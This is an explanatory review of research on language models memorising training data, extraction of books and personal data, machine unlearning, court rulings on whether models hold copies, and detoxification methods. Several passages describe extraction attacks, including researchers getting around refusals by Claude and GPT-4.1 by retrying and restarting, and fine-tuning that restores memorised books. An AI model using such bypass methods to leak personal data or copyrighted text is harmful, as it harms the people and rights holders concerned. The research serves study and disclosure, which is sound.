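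Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered training text from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. ChatGPT's instruction tuning and preference training had not removed this material.

The researchers in both studies were looking for memorised text, and in the second they used an attack that made the model abandon its usual behaviour. The 17% figure describes outputs under that attack, not how often an ordinary user would see a stranger's phone number. Both models are also old, but the results show that personal data can remain in a model that seldom reveals it in normal conversation.

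Measures designed for long passages work poorly for personal data. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion, so a correct number can be strong evidence of memorisation. A common phrase of the same length would be weak evidence. The matched comparison works better here than a fixed minimum length because researchers can compare the real number with invented numbers in the same format.

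### Books in open-weight models

Books are easier to study than private records because researchers have the full text and can publish what they find. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. For each book, they calculated the extraction probability for a 100-token window, moved the window forward by 10 characters, and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 windows.

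By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few titles almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words of the first chapter.

A model can memorise very little of its training text and still contain a complete novel, which an average over all the books would have hidden. These results fit neither the claim that language models store copies of everything nor the claim that they store only statistical patterns.

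The experiments used base models, and the window test gave the model 50 tokens of the book each time. Neither is typical of chatbot use. The results are more relevant to what a developer distributes when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the same tests.

The 0.1% threshold was also cautious. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared books with matched text from outside the training data, which lowered the threshold for claiming that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a 50-token passage to between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of roughly 0.29 to 0.38 per token. Unfamiliar prose apparently has so many possible continuations that even these probabilities are unusually high.

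A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorised, but a program that prompted the model a billion times a day would take about 270 million years, on average, to produce it once. The researchers propose calling a passage "extractable" only if there is valid evidence of memorisation and the model is almost certain to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. Under this definition, a model can contain a lot of text that nobody could get out by prompting.

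### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots are post-trained and often have output filters, both of which might keep memorised books from users. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four of these chatbots: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They supplied only a short opening from each book.

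The researchers counted only near-verbatim text that was in the right order and had at least 100 matching words in a row, allowing for small gaps. They first had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied without this. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage (words) | Cost of continuing the text |
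|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers recovered over 94% of each of four books from Claude, including two still under copyright in the United States, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. They recovered nothing of *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, from any of the models. As a control, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and that failed too. This makes it unlikely that the models were generating new text that happened to match the books.

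Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each model to recover as much text as they could. They warn against using the results to rank the models. For example, GPT-4.1 scored low in the main experiment, where its refusal to continue at the end of the first chapter limited how much text they recovered. The model had stored more of the text, which the researchers recovered by starting again from the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals.

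Ahmed and colleagues accept that some people would call this atypical use. Someone who wants to read *Harry Potter* can buy it for much less than $120, and nobody recovers most of a novel by accident. Shorter passages are more of a concern in everyday use, because two of the models continued copyrighted text on request. The researchers did not measure how often that happens in ordinary conversations. Their results describe the services as they were in 2025, although some were still vulnerable that December, 90 days after the researchers notified the companies.

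### Memorised text that survives post-training

Comparing different chatbots cannot show what post-training did to any one of them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta published. It measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within runs of at least five words matched in any of the model's outputs. The base model reached as much as 92% coverage, with matching runs of up to 2,680 words, while the instruction-tuned version reached only 10.5% to 24.5%. After the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami, its coverage of books by other authors rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

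The main experiments used three post-trained models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into prose, then tested it with summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, and the researchers generated 100 outputs for each excerpt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35%. After fine-tuning on Murakami alone, coverage of books by 32 other authors averaged 49%, and the highest results were around 85% to 90%. The longest run in a single output was more than 460 words. The three models also tended to reproduce the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90, which suggests that their developers used much of the same training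 data. Coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads, as expected if repetition drives memorisation.

To find out whether the choice of fine-tuning data mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami's novels with Virginia Woolf's, which are in the public domain, and got similar results. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced much lower coverage and far fewer long runs. They conclude that training on text like that seen in pre-training restores access to memorised books.

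In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of this. The figures count matches of five words, but researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from any fluent writer. The summaries are also a problem because they contain each excerpt's names, events and some of its wording, in the original order. Liu and colleagues removed matches that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary.

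Cooper points to the paper's own results, in which GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after fine-tuning on the machine-written stories, while its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Since coverage tripled without any longer passages being copied, it probably reflects something besides memorisation. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to describe.

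The paper contains two checks, presumably added in a later version, that answer part of this criticism. One compares books with outputs generated for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11%, well below the 35% and 49% from the main experiments but above GPT-4o's 7.4% before fine-tuning. However, the prompts summarised a different book, so this check cannot measure how much a summary of the right book gives away. Running the whole experiment on books published after the models were trained, as Cooper suggests, would measure this, but Liu and colleagues have not reported such a test.

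The other check breaks down coverage by the length of the matching run. For authors outside the fine-tuning data, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 49%, so less than 3% of a typical book came out in these long runs. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. The average coverage figure therefore greatly overstates how much of a typical book the models reproduced, but results like the one for *Coraline* are very hard to explain without memorisation.

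Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring back text from earlier training, but disputes how much text returns and whether it could replace the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone would have cost about $11,500, and notes that putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book. Cooper co-authored both earlier studies of books and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, so these sources are not independent. However, anyone can check the figures behind the main objections.

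Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words, which may be the most relevant result for ordinary users. After fine-tuning, about 40% of its matching runs longer than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one in the prompt. A writer using a model fine-tuned for creative writing could therefore receive a copied passage without asking for it or recognising it.

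## What removal means and who requires it

Unlike a database, a language model has no separate entry for a phone number that developers can delete with one command. The weights that help it produce the number also help it produce other text. Researchers therefore define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the forget set, the examples whose influence developers want to remove. Its behaviour should stay the same on the retain set, which is usually the rest of the training data.

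### The retrained model as the standard

Training involves chance, since a program sets the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, allow for this by comparing probabilities instead of single models. If A is the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure, exact unlearning requires:

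$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

The sign in the middle means that both sides are equally likely to produce any given set of weights. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting a finished model, because training with and without a record could produce the same weights. The guarantee has to come from the procedure, so a person who asks for deletion must trust the developer's account of that procedure or rely on an auditor.

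The simplest procedure is to retrain without the forget set. The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, which rules out a new run for every request. A developer could collect requests and retrain once a month, but that would still take more than 33 million GPU hours a year.

### Exact unlearning with shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the training each record can influence. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without passing any updates between them. Within each shard, the developer starts training on one slice of the data, adds the other slices one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. The developer combines the models' predictions by vote to classify a new input.

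Suppose there are 20 shards of 50 slices each, and someone asks to have a record in slice 31 of shard 7 deleted. The developer loads the weights saved before slice 31, deletes the record, and retrains from there. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they stay the same.

For a single request, sharding alone makes retraining 20 times faster. With R slices, slicing can speed it up by a further factor of (R + 1)/2, or 25.5 for R = 50, but only if the record is in the last slice. Averaged over all 50 slices, the further speedup is only about 1.5 times, because removing a record from an early slice requires repeating almost all of the shard's training.

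Bourtoule and colleagues used these numbers of shards and slices to test SISA on classification tasks:

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

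The speed-ups are small because requests land in different shards. Eight random requests would hit about 7 of the 20 shards, and 39 would hit about 17. Accuracy fell on ImageNet because each model trained on only a twentieth of an already difficult dataset. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without reacting to the models. If users request deletions because of a model's output, their requests depend on the data the model learned from, and the proof no longer applies.

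SISA fits large language models badly. Predicting text is harder than sorting photographs, so splitting the data would probably lower quality a lot. All 20 models would have to run for every token. A copy of GPT-3's weights takes 350 gigabytes, so saving 1,000 intermediate versions would take 350 terabytes. SISA also works best when each record is in only one shard, but passages from a popular novel appear on thousands of web pages, which a random split would scatter across all 20 shards.

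A developer also has to plan for SISA before training starts, because nobody can apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that work on language models mostly limits SISA to fine-tuning. To keep storage manageable, some versions train and save only small add-ons, similar in principle to LoRA. When SISA is limited to fine-tuning, its guarantee covers the fine-tuning data but not, for example, a phone number that the base model learned in pre-training.

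### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning aims for a model close to the retrained one rather than equivalent to it, usually by adjusting the existing weights. One of the methods that come with a proof makes a single correction, calculated from the slope and curvature of the loss, and adds random noise to mask any remaining influence of the removed data. However, Bourtoule and colleagues say this method suits simple models such as linear regression, and Bogen and colleagues say nearly all methods with proofs were designed for models that choose from a fixed set of answers.

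Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model during training, does not solve the problem either. The limit has to be above zero for the model to learn anything, so every record keeps some influence.

For language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the task in terms of output:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here p* stands for the output probabilities of the retrained model, 𝒫 for all the output probabilities that a method could produce, and D for a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. The best unlearned model is the one in 𝒫 closest to p*. However, p* is unknown, since unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

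Qiu and colleagues therefore propose a substitute goal that is easier to test. The model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. This differs from the ideal of matching a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model would still know any fact in the set that many other pages also mention, so an unlearned model that no longer knew such a fact would have moved away from the ideal.

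### Three aims

People use "unlearning" for at least three aims. Suppose a woman mentioned her diabetes in a forum post that ended up in the training data.

| Aim | What success would mean | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of given records | The model is as it would have been without her post | Compare it with a model trained without the post |
| Remove knowledge of a subject | The model has no information about her condition from any source | Ask about it in many ways, then train the model briefly and ask again |
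| Stop an output | The service does not tell users about her condition | Send ordinary and hostile prompts to the complete service and count the leaks |

Removing a record from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing the information in it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without one person's data, but a user then supplies her address and other public details. The model may correctly guess her medical condition from what it has learned about the health of similar people. A retrained model can also produce a deleted phone number because it has still learned the format of phone numbers, though this would rarely happen.

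CommonCanvas is an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but its training data included some people's own photographs in which the character happened to appear. The model can still draw him on request. Judged against a model retrained without the copyrighted pictures, CommonCanvas has nothing left to unlearn, yet Disney might well object to the drawings.

Blocking a model's output does not remove the information from the system. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the complete system needs information about him even if the image model has none.

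Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers often want to remove things that can't be specified as a set of training examples. A developer can delete a paper on designing viruses, but "how to make a toxic molecule" is not a single item in the dataset. If the developer deletes too little, the model may infer the missing information from what remains. Deleting everything related to Spider-Man could mean removing comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue. Even perfect unlearning would not control how people use the model's harmless-looking answers.

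The researchers conclude that unlearning alone is unlikely to achieve full legal compliance. Several work for Google or Microsoft, which benefit if lawmakers accept reasonable efforts in place of strict removal. Others are academics or staff of a civil-liberties organisation, and the validity of the examples does not depend on who wrote them.

### Personal data and dangerous knowledge

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. According to Ren and colleagues, the main grounds are that the organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent the person has since withdrawn. There are exceptions, including for some research. The right clearly covers a stored copy of the woman's forum post. Machine-learning researchers often assume it also covers a model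 trained on the post, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated.

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so an anonymous model would fall outside the right to erasure. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, did not accept that all models trained on personal data are anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of obtaining the personal data it was trained on from the model, deliberately or by accident, must be insignificant given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

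This makes extraction results like those for GPT-2 and ChatGPT relevant. A developer might use approximate unlearning to make extraction very unlikely and then argue that the model is anonymous. That argument would concern the whole model and would not prove that the developer had removed a particular person's record. Whether approximate unlearning can satisfy an erasure request remains unsettled. Bogen and colleagues expect that methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required removing a piece of training data.

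Some developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system, whether or not the law requires it. They want to remove the subject rather than a particular document, because the same facts may appear in hundreds of textbooks and papers. Ren and colleagues suggest that blocking the output may be enough in such cases. This seems reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers. It is less convincing for a model with published weights, since anyone can remove a filter or train the model further, and fine-tuning has already made models reproduce memorised books again.

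### Whether a model contains copies

For rights holders, the legal question is whether a trained model contains copies of their work. Two courts gave different answers within a week in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests, such as for the lyrics of a named song, produced large parts of the text almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they request.

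On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translation quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). It held that it did not need to settle how memorisation works in detail, so GEMA did not have to show which weights held which song. The exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not copies in the model itself (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

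In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion had trained on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its two main claims during the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped the claim over training because it could not show that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim over the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Getty still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, but the High Court rejected this on 4 November. The judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by IRIS Merlin) and that its weights were purely the product of learned patterns and features.

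The Munich court could be right about well-known lyrics in GPT-4 and the London court about Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion, since some models have memorised a few books almost completely and most books hardly at all. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* likewise limits the London ruling to models that do not store copies in their weights. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. A model that can write out a novel also does so with patterns learned in training, so calling the weights "patterns" does not settle whether they contain a copy. The Munich court's approach of examining a model's output fits the research on memorisation better.

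The same Munich chamber took this approach again on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. GEMA had prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody or rhythm. According to the court's press release, published by DATEV, the judges found that the songs Suno produced were too long and complex to resemble the originals by chance. They also rejected Suno's defence of fair use under American law. Two American rulings had accepted this defence, but the judges considered those cases different because users had not received substantial parts of the training data. The same judge presided over the OpenAI case, so the ruling adds little independent support.

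None of these disputes has reached a final decision. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI has appealed and maintains that its models store no copies that someone could simply retrieve. The Suno ruling was also open to appeal. In the London case, Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to argue that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable for a model that has memorised nothing, and unlearning particular pictures would not remove that liability.

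Under the Munich court's reasoning, the contents of the weights matter. A filter could stop a chatbot from reciting the lyrics but would leave the copy in the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. None of the three rulings decided whether approximate unlearning would be enough. GEMA obtained the lyrics from OpenAI's models with simple questions, so it is still unclear how a court would treat a model that produces them only after further fine-tuning.

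## How toxic output is reduced

Detoxification reduces how often a model produces insulting, hateful or threatening text. Unlike a request to erase a phone number or a lawsuit over song lyrics, most complaints about toxic output do not concern particular text, since a model can write an insult that appears nowhere in its training data. Detoxification mostly aims to stop such output, so researchers judge it by what the model writes.

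### Measuring toxicity

The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, for which the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. An online classifier, Perspective API, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They adjusted the scores so that 0.5 can be read as a 50% chance of toxicity, and researchers count scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

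The main result is the toxicity probability, the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For the five models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was between 82% and 90% with toxic prompts and still between 44% and 60% with harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts that most often led to toxic continuations contained an opening quotation mark or ended in words like "full of".

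These figures are higher than the risk for a single answer because they measure the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce GPT-3's figure of 50%. But a service with many users generates far more than 25 continuations, so even a risk that low would probably lead to some toxic output.

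The classifier also makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its labels on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2. A method can therefore lower the score partly by avoiding wording that the classifier scores as toxic, whether or not it is.

### Why toxicity is hard to list

Toxic text is harder to collect in a forget set than pages about a person, which a developer can find by searching the training data for the person's name. Toxicity is a property of how people write, and it is spread over the whole corpus. The Perspective classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, although OpenAI had already excluded offensive Reddit forums. A forget set based on these ratings would contain roughly 340,000 of the corpus's about 8 million documents, and a different classifier or threshold would select a different set.

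A list of pages that score above a toxicity threshold would include a lot of harmless text. In the sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, toxicity was usually confined to one half. A toxic document may contain only one abusive paragraph, and a news report may quote a threat in order to condemn it. Pages below the threshold still contain insults, and a model that had seen none of the listed pages could combine ordinary words into a new insult.

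Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanity and slurs lowered its toxicity probability on harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%. Continuing its pre-training on non-toxic web pages lowered that figure to 23%, but the probability on toxic prompts was still 59%.

### Steering each token

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) leaves the model's weights alone and changes its choice of each token. The method uses two further models. The researchers fine-tuned an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic online comments and an "expert" on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. At every position, all three models score every token in the vocabulary, and the program combines the raw scores z:

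$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + a\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})\big)$$

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the base model is choosing between an insult and a neutral word, and a is 1:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 73% | 12% |
| Neutral word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 88% |

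With a = 2, the value used in the main experiments, the insult's probability would fall to 0.7%. To keep the text fluent, the program chooses only from tokens to which the base model gives a fairly high probability.

The expert helps because the anti-expert has learned the general style of online comments as well as the insults. The expert has learned the same style, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of it and leaves the difference in toxicity. The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced the expert with the base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, here measured with a larger GPT-2, and a higher value means less natural text.

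| Method | Toxicity probability on harmless prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Further pre-training on non-toxic pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| DExperts without a separate expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Human raters found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's. They picked it as less toxic only about 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2's. The raters compared single continuations, most of which are harmless with or without steering.

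The method needs little toxic text. Training experts on about 650 comments took three minutes and greatly reduced toxic output. Small experts can also steer a larger model whose weights are private, as Liu and colleagues showed with a version of GPT-3 available to them only through OpenAI's paid service. However, generating each token requires running three models, and anyone who can run the base model by itself gets its original behaviour.

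Results for steering methods depend heavily on the set-up. PPLM, an earlier method, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 17% for PPLM on harmless prompts, one of their best results. But each continuation took 14 seconds, so they sampled only 10 per prompt, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce toxic text. Liu and colleagues tested it on a larger GPT-2 and measured 51.8%, almost the same as without steering.

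### Subtracting what toxic training adds

Another approach makes the model more toxic in order to find out which way to move its weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They call the difference a task vector. They then moved the original model the opposite way:

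$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

For example, if training on toxic text raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight is 0.47 in the edited model when λ = 1. The researchers chose λ by testing several values on separate data.

The original model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time, the deliberately toxic model 57%, and the edited model 0.8%. The edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction had no effect, so the direction matters. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic text badly, also eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above ten billion, leaving the model useless.

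These percentages come from 1,000 texts per model, so the comparison is between roughly 48 toxic texts and 8. The method also seems to work less well on Llama 2 7B, a newer model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain task vectors did not reduce its toxicity effectively. Part of the vector is common to many kinds of fine-tuning, and subtracting that part harms general ability. The researchers compared the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and removed the part they had in common. Subtracting the rest reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

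### What preference optimisation changes inside the model

DPO can reduce toxicity if the preferred response in each pair is harmless and the rejected one is toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made 24,576 such pairs by having GPT-2 Medium continue Wikipedia sentences, once normally and once with PPLM steering it towards abuse. On 1,199 prompts selected to provoke extreme output, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

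The researchers then looked for the cause inside the network. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of units called neurons. Its output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector x is the layer's input. The vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and f turns the match between x and kᵢ into an activation mᵢ. The neuron contributes the vector vᵢ, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vᵢ promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

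DPO had barely changed these vectors. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the input x, so it activated the toxic neurons less. If a neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.5, it contributes a quarter as much, although its vector is unchanged. The model had learned to bypass the toxic neurons without removing them. The researchers confirmed this by restoring the original level of toxicity with a small edit to the weights. They suspect that DPO changes so little because it penalizes moving away from the reference model.

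Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. In models that had not been through DPO, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activations to their average values after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. If those neurons were the main cause of DPO's effect, the reduction should have been nearly as large as with DPO itself.

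According to Yang and colleagues, DPO reduces toxicity through changes spread over all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contribute less to the toxic direction and the others contribute more, for a net reduction. The reduction comes from neurons that point towards toxicity becoming less active and neurons that point away from it becoming more active. Changing all the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but slightly less than DPO did in Llama and Gemma.

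Both papers, which share Lee as an author, report that DPO barely changes the weights, but they differ on how many neurons matter. If toxicity depended on only a few neurons, a developer might be able to delete them, but the second paper's results make that look much less promising for larger models.

### Unlearning toxic behaviour

Lee and colleagues asked whether training could remove a network's toxic regions instead of avoiding them. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) combines preference optimisation with the erasure of internal representations for this purpose.

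Other researchers apply unlearning methods directly and need a substitute for the missing forget set. *Reveal and Release* (2025) uses toxic text generated by the model itself, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers trained one small add-on on this text and another on text to retain, then subtracted the first and added the second. The two add-ons changed the network in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity of about 0.05, so subtracting one should interfere little with the other. The paper reports a strong reduction in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. The method doesn't require anyone to collect abusive text, but it can only cover the kinds of abuse that the model produces when asked.

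IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content* reports that a team led by Nathalie Baracaldo reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without affecting its accuracy on other tasks. IBM does not say which Llama model this was, how the team measured toxicity, or which paper contains the experiment, so the figures are hard to compare with others. The article also describes SPUNGE, an IBM method that splits the unwanted data into parts, unlearns each one separately and merges the resulting models, but does not link the toxicity result to this method. Baracaldo says that unlearning methods are still at an early stage and do not yet scale well.

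The 2025 experiments on task vectors and self-generated data used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They provide little evidence about how often current commercial chatbots produce toxic text, or which of these methods their developers use.

### Harm to dialects and mentions of identity

Gehman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers overestimated the toxicity of text in African-American English and of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man". One reason is that the classifiers rely heavily on individual words. If many of the training comments that mention gay people are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

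Detoxifying a language model can make it less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, where they gave detoxified models prompts in different dialects and prompts that mentioned different groups, then judged the results with automatic tests and human raters. They trace the problem to misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets.

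The DExperts formula shows how reducing toxicity could also make a model avoid writing about gay people. Suppose the anti-expert scores "gay" 1 higher than the expert does, only because the word is common in toxic comments, and the two models agree on the alternatives. With a = 2, the word's odds against each alternative fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, even in a sentence about a wedding. The toxicity classifier may share this bias, so the toxicity score would probably improve. A developer who looked only at that score would miss the harm to gay users, who would find that the model avoids writing about them.

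### Toxic text in pre-training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic training data can help reduce toxic output, because a model that represents toxicity clearly is easier to steer away from it. They started from the finding that DPO bypasses toxicity instead of removing it, and reasoned that if post-training cannot erase a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge before post-training.

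A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in the training data may share its direction with common, unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from the rare concept then disturbs the common ones too. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as researchers added more data about it.

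For the main experiment, they trained a series of 1-billion-weight OLMo models on the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Before any post-training, toxic data had the expected effect. The average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 31.15 with clean data and 46.08 with 10% from 4chan. After post-training, the order was reversed:

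| Share of 4chan data | Toxicity after SFT | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.00 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 26.21 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 25.78 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 25.81 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 26.39 | 15.97 |

With DPO, the model trained on 10% toxic data had less than half the toxicity score of the model trained on clean data, and its loss on ordinary web text was nearly the same (2.73 against 2.71). With SFT, the benefit of including toxic data was small.

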